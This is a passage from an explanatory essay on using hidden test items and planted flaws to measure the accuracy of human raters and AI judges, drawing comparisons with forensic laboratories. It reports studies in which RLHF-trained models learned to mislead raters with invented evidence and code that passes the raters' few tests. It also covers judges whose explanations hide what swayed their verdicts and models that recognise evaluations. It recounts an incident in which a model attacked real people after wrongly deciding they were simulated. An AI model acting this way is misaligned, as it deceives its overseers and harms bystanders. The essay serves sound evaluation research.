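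McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' poor results mainly to short reviews. The reviewers also did not know some of the software libraries, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. Raters who only have to choose between two answers may well look less closely than these reviewers, whose whole job was to find faults.

The models also reported more faults that did not exist. A rater who complains about everything would score well on a test that counts only the flaws caught, so the test has to include sound answers as well. *EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A rater's score therefore depends heavily on the size of the planted flaws.

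McAleese and colleagues also looked for natural errors that raters had missed by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques marked "flawless" answers down to a similar degree only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so it is not the error rate for all "flawless" answers. A confident critique may also persuade a reviewer of a fault that isn't there. Still, the results suggest that a second unaided rater misses much of what the first one missed.

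### Answers that mislead raters

Training a model on raters' approval can make its mistakes harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers a long passage supported, and could see the model's argument for one of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

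RLHF barely made the models' answers more accurate, but raters approved far more of the wrong ones:

| Task | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | After | All judgements that were wrong, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

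In the first row, raters did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they had not become lazier. The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests raters thought to run.

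The programming result comes partly from the study's design. A pilot had shown that people check programs with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, which directly targeted a known weakness of the raters. The reading results don't have this problem, and one of the two reward models used there learned from ordinary users' preferences on a public website. Both tasks used small models and short time limits, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

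The raters stayed the same while their accuracy fell, so a rater's score on gold items made from last year's answers may be a poor measure of how well he or she judges a newer model's answers. Unlike the fingerprints burglars leave, a model's answers are shaped by RLHF, which selects for answers that get past the raters. Test makers therefore have to make new gold items from each new model's output.

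### How this compares with the forensic laboratory

**Volume.** Khan's annotators can complete two batches a day, each with three gold items. At that pace, one person answers 299 gold items in 50 working days. That many items give a 95% chance of catching at least one error from someone who errs 1% of the time. A Houston print examiner who gets one hidden case a month would need 25 years to reach the same number. But the stock of gold items has to be large, because Ango Hub normally shows each person a given item only once.

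If a tenth of the tasks are gold items, the remaining labels cost about 11% more. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and AI models at deciding whether "they" means one person or several. Its crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, which would rise to about $45.50 if a tenth of the tasks were gold items. The researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of their 41 workers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Checks that removed careless workers early could easily pay for themselves. Staff time adds to the cost, though. Houston needs about two full-time employees to run its programme, and hard gold items are expensive if an expert has to spend an hour establishing each answer.

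**Realism.** Houston's quality staff have to imitate officers' handwriting and find guns that no examiner has seen before. A gold item copied from real work looks like any other item, so it needs no disguise. Realism becomes a problem again only when someone plants a flaw, because the flaw may look artificial. Both kinds of test also have to stay out of real records. Ango Hub archives the gold copies separately and leaves them out of the standard export of labels. If developers accidentally trained a model on a planted flaw that raters had approved, they would be rewarding the flaw.

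The person who made a test fingerprint knows whose finger left it. But the answer to a gold item is usually another person's judgement, much like the expected answers that Houston's firearms manager supplies. Khan points out that her team hired annotators because it did not have the answers. Agreement between annotators cannot replace an answer key, just as blind verification cannot replace a hidden test.

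*Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference ratings often have no true label, because people like different things. In its 2022 work on RLHF, the AI company Anthropic let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It removed only a few whose work was very poor, and did not select raters by how often they agreed, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). A gold item about which of two polite answers is warmer would mostly measure whether a rater shares the test maker's taste. Hidden tests make more sense for the factual parts of a rating, such as whether a program works or a cited source exists.

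### When the right answer is hard to know

Even when a right answer exists, someone has to know it to create a gold item, and raters most need checking on answers that nobody can easily judge. Liu and colleagues' method picks the pairs with the most obvious answers, so a careful rater who knows little about the subject could pass every gold item and still approve a subtly wrong proof. Commercial fingerprint tests have a similar weakness when their prints are easier than those in casework.

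Test makers can narrow the gap by having more time or better tools than the rater. Wen and colleagues took the answers to their reading questions from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit, and they checked each program with an average of 34 tests. McAleese and colleagues paired solutions to competition programming problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. They succeeded less often on harder problems. This method supplies the natural errors with known answers that a hidden test needs, but it works only where a computer or a patient expert can settle the question.

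Raters are easier to test on parts of a long piece of work than on the whole. A test maker may know that one calculation in a long analysis is wrong without knowing whether the final advice is good. Potato's *Quality Control Features* describes a research tool that can check raters on the separate steps of an AI agent's work.

Planting a flaw avoids much of the difficulty. A test maker who changes a plus sign to a minus knows the line is now wrong. The rest of the answer has to be sound, or a rater might reject it for a real fault the test maker missed. The result is informative only if raters notice planted flaws about as often as natural ones.

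Suppose raters catch 80 of 100 planted flaws and also find 40 natural ones. If both kinds are equally likely to be caught, there were about 50 natural flaws and the raters missed ten. If natural flaws are only half as likely to be caught, there were about 100 and the raters missed 60. The planted flaws cannot show which of these is true.

The evidence suggests that planted errors differ from natural ones, though not always in the same direction. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors planted were more severe and harder to find than the natural bugs in the same study. But raters had already caught all of those natural bugs, so the comparison leaves out the errors nobody noticed, which matter most. CriticGPT, which had trained largely on planted bugs, learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among them. Raters who practised on planted flaws might learn to do the same.

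In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), an AI model inserted contradictions into research papers, and every AI reviewing system did worse on real mistakes than on these. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Every system missed the same seven, all of them places where he had deleted information. A test maker who only inserts false statements would not learn whether raters notice what is missing. Litvak does not know how his errors compare with those in real papers.

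Wen and colleagues give a further warning, though it concerns software rather than human raters. A method that measures a model's internal activity had detected flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write them, but it did little better than chance on errors that arose from ordinary RLHF.

McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert flaws that resemble their own mistakes. Answers that raters had called flawless, but in which CriticGPT found problems, could be an even better source of test items. If an expert confirmed the problem, the answer would contain a natural error that a rater had already missed. Such items would still leave out every error that neither the critic nor the expert could find, and no hidden test can measure how raters perform on those.

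### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater may also pass a gold item by having an AI model answer it instead of judging it themselves. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those 100 had seen answers that they believed an AI model had written. The paper also cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers use AI models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of workers on one platform admitted using them for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

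These figures concern written answers, so the share of raters who ask a chatbot which of two answers is better could be higher or lower. That kind of AI use would be harder to detect, because the researchers mostly noticed AI use from the style of the writing or from unusually fast work, and a click on "answer A" contains no writing. Warnings and blocks on copying text may discourage some workers, but determined ones can get around them.

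If a rater pastes a gold item into a chatbot, the score partly measures the chatbot. This is especially a problem for items with obvious answers, because a chatbot will probably get them right. The developer then mistakes the chatbot's answers for reliable human judgment. If the chatbot has the same blind spots as the model being trained, the rater's approval adds almost no information.

AI help does not have to make ratings worse. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors who worked openly with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. A developer that allows such help should test the rater and the model together. A developer that wants independent human judgement could include gold items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong. A rater who repeatedly gives the chatbot's wrong answer has probably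 copied it. The developer would need to replace these items whenever the chatbots improve.

Some companies now use AI to check raters' work. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* describes AI agents that review contributors' work for truthfulness and consistency. The agents have to match expert human reviewers before the company uses them. An agent that meets this standard could still miss the same errors as the experts.

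## Hidden test items for AI models that act as raters

AI judges, which are models that score or compare the outputs of AI models, now do much of the rating that developers once paid people to do. They cost less than human raters and can rate far more answers. Developers use their scores to compare models, report benchmark results and decide which answers to reward in training. Developers often report the share of answers that a judge marks correct as if it were the share that is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that these two shares generally differ because judges based on large language models (LLMs) make mistakes. Hidden test items can show how large the difference is.

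### What an AI judge receives and returns

An AI judge is usually a general-purpose language model with written instructions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes two common arrangements. In one, the judge picks the better of two models' answers to the same question, which gives each model a win rate. In the other, it grades one answer at a time against a rubric or an answer key.

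*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) told its AI judge to return only a single letter, A or B, with no explanation. A strict version of the rubric made any material factual error a reason to reject an answer. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, by Selvam and Ghosh (2026), the judges returned a verdict, the claim that was wrong, the source passage it contradicted, an explanation and a confidence level.

An explanation helps people check a verdict, but it may leave out what caused the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and Ghahroodi (2026) attached invented labels to answers, for example attributing them to an expert, an ordinary person or an AI model. The labels shifted the verdicts of six judge models, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the labels.

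### From test items to a corrected error rate

Suppose an AI judge reads a chatbot's answers and flags those that contain a factual error. A tester mixes in some answers with known flaws and some known to be sound, using the same format and instructions, as with gold items for human raters. Software removes the test items before anyone reports the results.

The test items give two rates:

- **Sensitivity:** the share of flawed answers that the judge flags.
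- **Specificity:** the share of sound answers that the judge passes.

(Lee and Fiedler use these two words the other way round, because they count correct answers instead of flawed ones.)

The judge flags some flawed answers and, by mistake, some sound ones, so

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

where the true share is the share of answers that are really flawed. Solving for it gives

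true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 12% of the answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true share of flawed answers is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 93 are flawed. The judge flags 75 of them and misses 18. It also flags 45 of the 907 sound answers, so more than a third of its 120 flags are false alarms.

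The raw 12% is too high because there are so many sound answers that the judge's false alarms outnumber its misses. For this judge, the two cancel out when 20% of the answers are flawed, and above that the raw figure is too low. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test.

The corrected figure also has a margin of error, which depends heavily on the number of test items. Suppose the judge has rated 10,000 ordinary answers, 100 flawed test items and 100 sound ones. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% margin of about 5.3 percentage points either side of 9.3%. Nearly all of this margin comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, since most of the ordinary answers are sound. Adding 900 flawed test items would reduce the margin only to 5.2 points, while adding 900 sound ones would reduce it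 to 2.1. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with about ten items of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

Some test items need no answer key. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that alters an answer in ways that should reverse the rater's verdict, or in ways that should not affect it, such as changing the layout, paraphrasing the answer or making it longer. If the verdict changes with the layout, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Such items reveal inconsistency but do not measure sensitivity or specificity.

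### When the correction fails

The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags sound answers as often as flawed ones. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the result by 1.3 points when *J* is 0.75 and by 10 points when *J* is 0.1. When *J* is 0, no formula can correct the flagged share because the flags contain no information.

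If the judge in the example had flagged only 3% of the answers, the formula would give an impossible result, −2.7%. Chance could explain this, or the judge may raise fewer false alarms in its ordinary work than on the test items. Reporting the result as zero would hide that possible difference.

Measuring a judge's error rates once and using them for every model it grades saves work. According to Lee and colleagues, the correction still works when the proportion of wrong answers changes, provided that the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler found that this condition can fail badly. When Mistral Large judged two small models' answers to biology questions, its *J* was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. On mathematics questions the gap was smaller, 0.52 against 0.40.

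In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using one set of error rates for both models made the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that made the wrong ranking look conclusive. In simulations, large differences in *J* made the shared correction less accurate than no correction. In another method, PPI++, people label a sample of each model's answers, and the judge's verdicts on the rest are then used to adjust their result. This works better with weak judges, but every new model needs new human labels.

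**Planted flaws may be easier to catch than natural ones.** Suppose the judge catches 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of natural ones. The true share of flawed answers in the example is then 0.07 / 0.35, or 20%, more than twice the corrected figure. As with human raters, results on the planted flaws cannot show this difference, but a tester could detect it by having experts read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. About 2% of those answers would be flawed if the judge caught 80% of natural flaws, compared with 14% if it caught 40%. A sample of about 100 answers would be enough to distinguish these two cases, as long as the experts could see the flaws themselves.

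### How many planted errors AI models catch

Early tests were very small. Liu and Shah put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers, and AI models found seven of them, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). Several much larger tests followed in 2026, with detection rates from almost zero to about 90%, depending mostly on the kind of error and the information the model was given.

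AI judges catch most false facts when they can compare an answer with its source. Selvam and Ghosh altered a fact in a set of source passages, changing, for example, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. They had AI models answer questions from the altered passages, then gave the answers to judges along with the original passages. Because the models wrote the false sentences themselves, the errors read like the rest of the answer. Three judges (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) flagged between 78% and 91% of the answers that had adopted a false fact, but only 67% of those that gave both the true and the false version.

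Selvam and Ghosh's results also show that a test can easily understate specificity. The judges flagged many answers that had avoided the planted error, and these flags looked like false alarms. When people reviewed 25 of these cases, they found no clear false alarm, and many of the answers contained some other real error. Someone therefore has to check the "sound" test items as carefully as the flawed ones.

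AI judges have much more trouble with faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer alone. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer.) The judges' only job was to approve or reject the reasoning:

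| Judge | Approved the original | Approved the altered version | Sensitivity | Specificity | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 93% | 93% | 7% | 93% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 98% | 98% | 2% | 98% | 0.00 |
| R1-distill | 90% | 92% | 8% | 90% | −0.02 |

For this kind of error, the judges' verdicts are useless and the correction is impossible. A judge that checked each step would have detected the wrong number, even if a number that affects nothing later is arguably more like a typing error than a flaw in the reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues found that two of the judges rejected far more solutions when the final answer was wrong, though less often if the same wrong number appeared throughout the solution. R1-distill approved most wrong answers too. Someone who tested only with wrong final answers could conclude that the first two judges were checking the reasoning.

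Errors in scientific papers give intermediate results. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions:

| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
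|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

More capable models have come out since and may well catch more. The effect of the instructions matters more for testing, because a sensitivity measured with one set of instructions can be several times too high or too low for the same model with another set.

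The models were weakest at spotting false statements about what a cited paper had found. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of these errors in machine learning but only 18% in astrophysics, probably because it had learned more of the machine learning literature. A system built by Zubeldia and colleagues had to look up every cited paper, and it caught 47% of these errors in astrophysics. Claude Code could look up the papers but never did, and it caught 27%.

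A small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews of machine learning papers caught less than 2% of the planted errors. It had learned to write like a reviewer, but that seems to have very little to do with finding mistakes.

The study's numbers are hard to use in a correction for two reasons. First, its false positive rates, which are below 10% for most systems, are the share of *complaints* about unaltered papers that were wrong, but calculating specificity requires dividing by the number of sound items. Fingerprint error rates are easily misread in the same way. Second, other AI models decided whether each review had caught the planted error. They agreed unanimously at the first attempt in 93.5% of cases, but a person checked their decisions for only one paper.

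In Litvak's test with psychology papers, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30. Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors, but nobody checked how many of the comments were correct. The models had found nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak had to write harder ones.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a much weaker result. It gave a judge, Qwen2.5-7B, 493 pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a rubric and one to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should in 37.7% of the pairs. Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, so this figure is a poor guide to how well the best current models would do. But developers who want to save money do use small judges, and a test like this would show them how reliable those judges are.

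### What is easier than with human examiners

An AI judge can complete the 3,000 tests in an afternoon, whereas a forensic laboratory might need 25 years. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 reviewed a paper with ten planted errors for about 30 cents. At that rate, 3,000 planted errors would cost about $90.

Making the errors can also take little work. For *FLAWS* (2025), two AI models planted more than 13,000 errors in 623 papers, each aimed at one of the paper's main claims. Checking the errors takes more work. Litvak spot-checked his 100 errors and admits to "some unease" about whether all of them are valid.

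Testers can also give an AI judge the same item many times, because a model that starts each task afresh has no memory of earlier ones, whereas a fingerprint examiner may remember a pair of prints. A tester can therefore submit one answer with and without its flaw, or swap the order of two answers, and attribute any change in the verdict to that difference or to the model's randomness. Taşaltı and colleagues had every judge rate five versions of each solution, three times each. To do something similar with fingerprint examiners, Dror and colleagues had to wait years and disguise old cases.

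Repeating an item doesn't replace adding new ones, though. It shows whether the judge rates that item consistently, but the judge could give the same wrong rating each time.

Human examiners differ in accuracy, but copies of a model that run with the same settings, instructions and tools have the same error rates. A company that runs 10,000 such copies as judges therefore has only one set of error rates to measure.

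### What is harder

Identical copies share blind spots. An independent second examiner would catch most false fingerprint identifications, but a second copy of the same AI judge offers much less protection. When Litvak ran the same models three times, the extra runs found no additional errors.

Combining different models helped far more. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91 of Litvak's 100 errors, while the best one alone caught 71. Adding two commercial review tools raised the total to 93. But combining judges also combines their false alarms. If two judges each pass 95% of sound answers and their mistakes are independent, only about 90% of sound answers will pass both.

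A judge may also overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human code reviewers with AI, concedes that a model may fail to flag the kind of security hole it often writes. Selvam and Ghosh tested for this effect by having three models judge their own and one another's answers. Judges caught errors in their own model's answers about as often as the other judges did (a difference of 0.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to +1.7). But the errors came from altered source passages, so the models would not have made them unprompted. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether judges miss the mistakes they tend to make, though it is good evidence against simple favouritism.

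Test items can also leak into training data. A judge that has learned the answers will do well on the test items but no better on the rest of its work. Taşaltı and colleagues note that problems from a well-known American mathematics competition appear in public datasets within days. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing papers posted after the models' training data ended, but then published the errors, so future models may learn them. Litvak did the same, and acknowledges that those errors are no longer useful once published. A company that wants to keep testing its judge has to keep its items private or make new ones.

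Every new version of the judge needs testing again, and providers do not always announce a new version. Several of the model names that Litvak used refer to whatever version the provider currently offers, so the model behind the name can change from one day to the next. This is a reason to include a few hidden items regularly rather than run a single large test, since a sudden fall in the judge's score would reveal the change. According to Fiedler's results, a new model *being judged* can also make the old error rates invalid.

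### How often AI models notice that they are being tested

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that, in 2025, Needham and colleagues systematically studied how models distinguish tests from real use. It also cites Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often tell that it was in an alignment evaluation, and what the evaluation was for. An alignment evaluation is a staged situation that shows whether a model behaves badly when it has the chance. An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, had remarked without prompting that a search task looked like a test.

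*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are better at detecting tests, and that this ability rises with size along a regular curve. A model's internal activity can also differ between test prompts and ordinary ones without the model mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. For every model, it would rate a random test prompt as more likely to be a test than a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

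The highest figures come from the newest models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure, counting only cases in which the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts met this standard, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for not publishing how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

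The 96% is not comparable to the recognition rate for Houston's examiners, because a model that considers whether it might be in a test has not concluded that it is. It may have the same thought during real work, as the Dutch firearms examiners did. Mistaking real people for part of a test can have serious results. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in later reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated.

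### Whether these findings apply to AI judges

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often an AI judge recognises hidden test items in its ordinary work. The rate could well be lower than 96%. An alignment evaluation often requires an invented situation, with a company, emails and a temptation, and any implausible detail may reveal that it is a test. A judge's hidden test item is a question and an answer, like everything else the judge receives. Many of its ordinary tasks are also benchmark questions, so looking like a test would not set a hidden item apart.

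A planted flaw can leave traces. Taşaltı and colleagues altered some solutions by cutting off the last quarter and putting the final answer back on a new line, which left a visible gap. A single number changed to a nearby one is harder to spot. Hidden items may also differ from the rest of the work by being shorter, cleaner or about different subjects, like the bullets that Houston's examiners found "too clean".

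As with human examiners, recognizing a test matters only if it affects the verdicts. If a judge examined suspected tests more carefully, its measured sensitivity would be too high. In the earlier example, if measured sensitivity were 0.80 but the judge caught only 60% of flaws in ordinary answers, the true share of flawed answers would be 12.7%, not 9.3%. A judge that treated every task as a possible test would probably take the same care with each, so its scores on hidden items could be accurate even if the possibility of a test came up 96% of the time.

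Items taken from real use should be harder to recognise, as with gold items for people, but apparently nobody has tested this on AI judges. The classifier that separated test prompts from ordinary ones must have relied on some difference between them, and using real items would remove at least the differences that come from writing a test by hand. However, experts have to find the flaws in real items before these can serve as tests. Selvam and Ghosh's method is a useful compromise because the tester controls the error but a model writes the answer in its usual way.

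Reading a judge's reasoning is an unreliable way to measure whether it recognized a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that routine reasoning about how to assess an answer can look like awareness of a test, and a judge's reasoning consists almost entirely of such assessment. A judge that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it, since the judges that Marioriyad and colleagues studied hardly ever mentioned the labels that had swayed them.

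A tester could instead give a separate copy of the judge a mix of hidden and ordinary items and ask it which are tests. If the copy picks out hidden items no more often than ordinary ones, the judge probably can't recognise them either. This improves on the Dutch questionnaires because asking a copy cannot make the working judge more suspicious.

The effect of recognition on the verdicts is also easy to measure. The tester can submit each item twice, once unmarked and once with a note saying it is a test, as medical researchers did when they divided blood specimens between declared and hidden samples. A large difference in sensitivity would mean that recognition could seriously distort the results. A small difference would be reassuring, though a model may respond differently to a note than when it infers that an item is a test.
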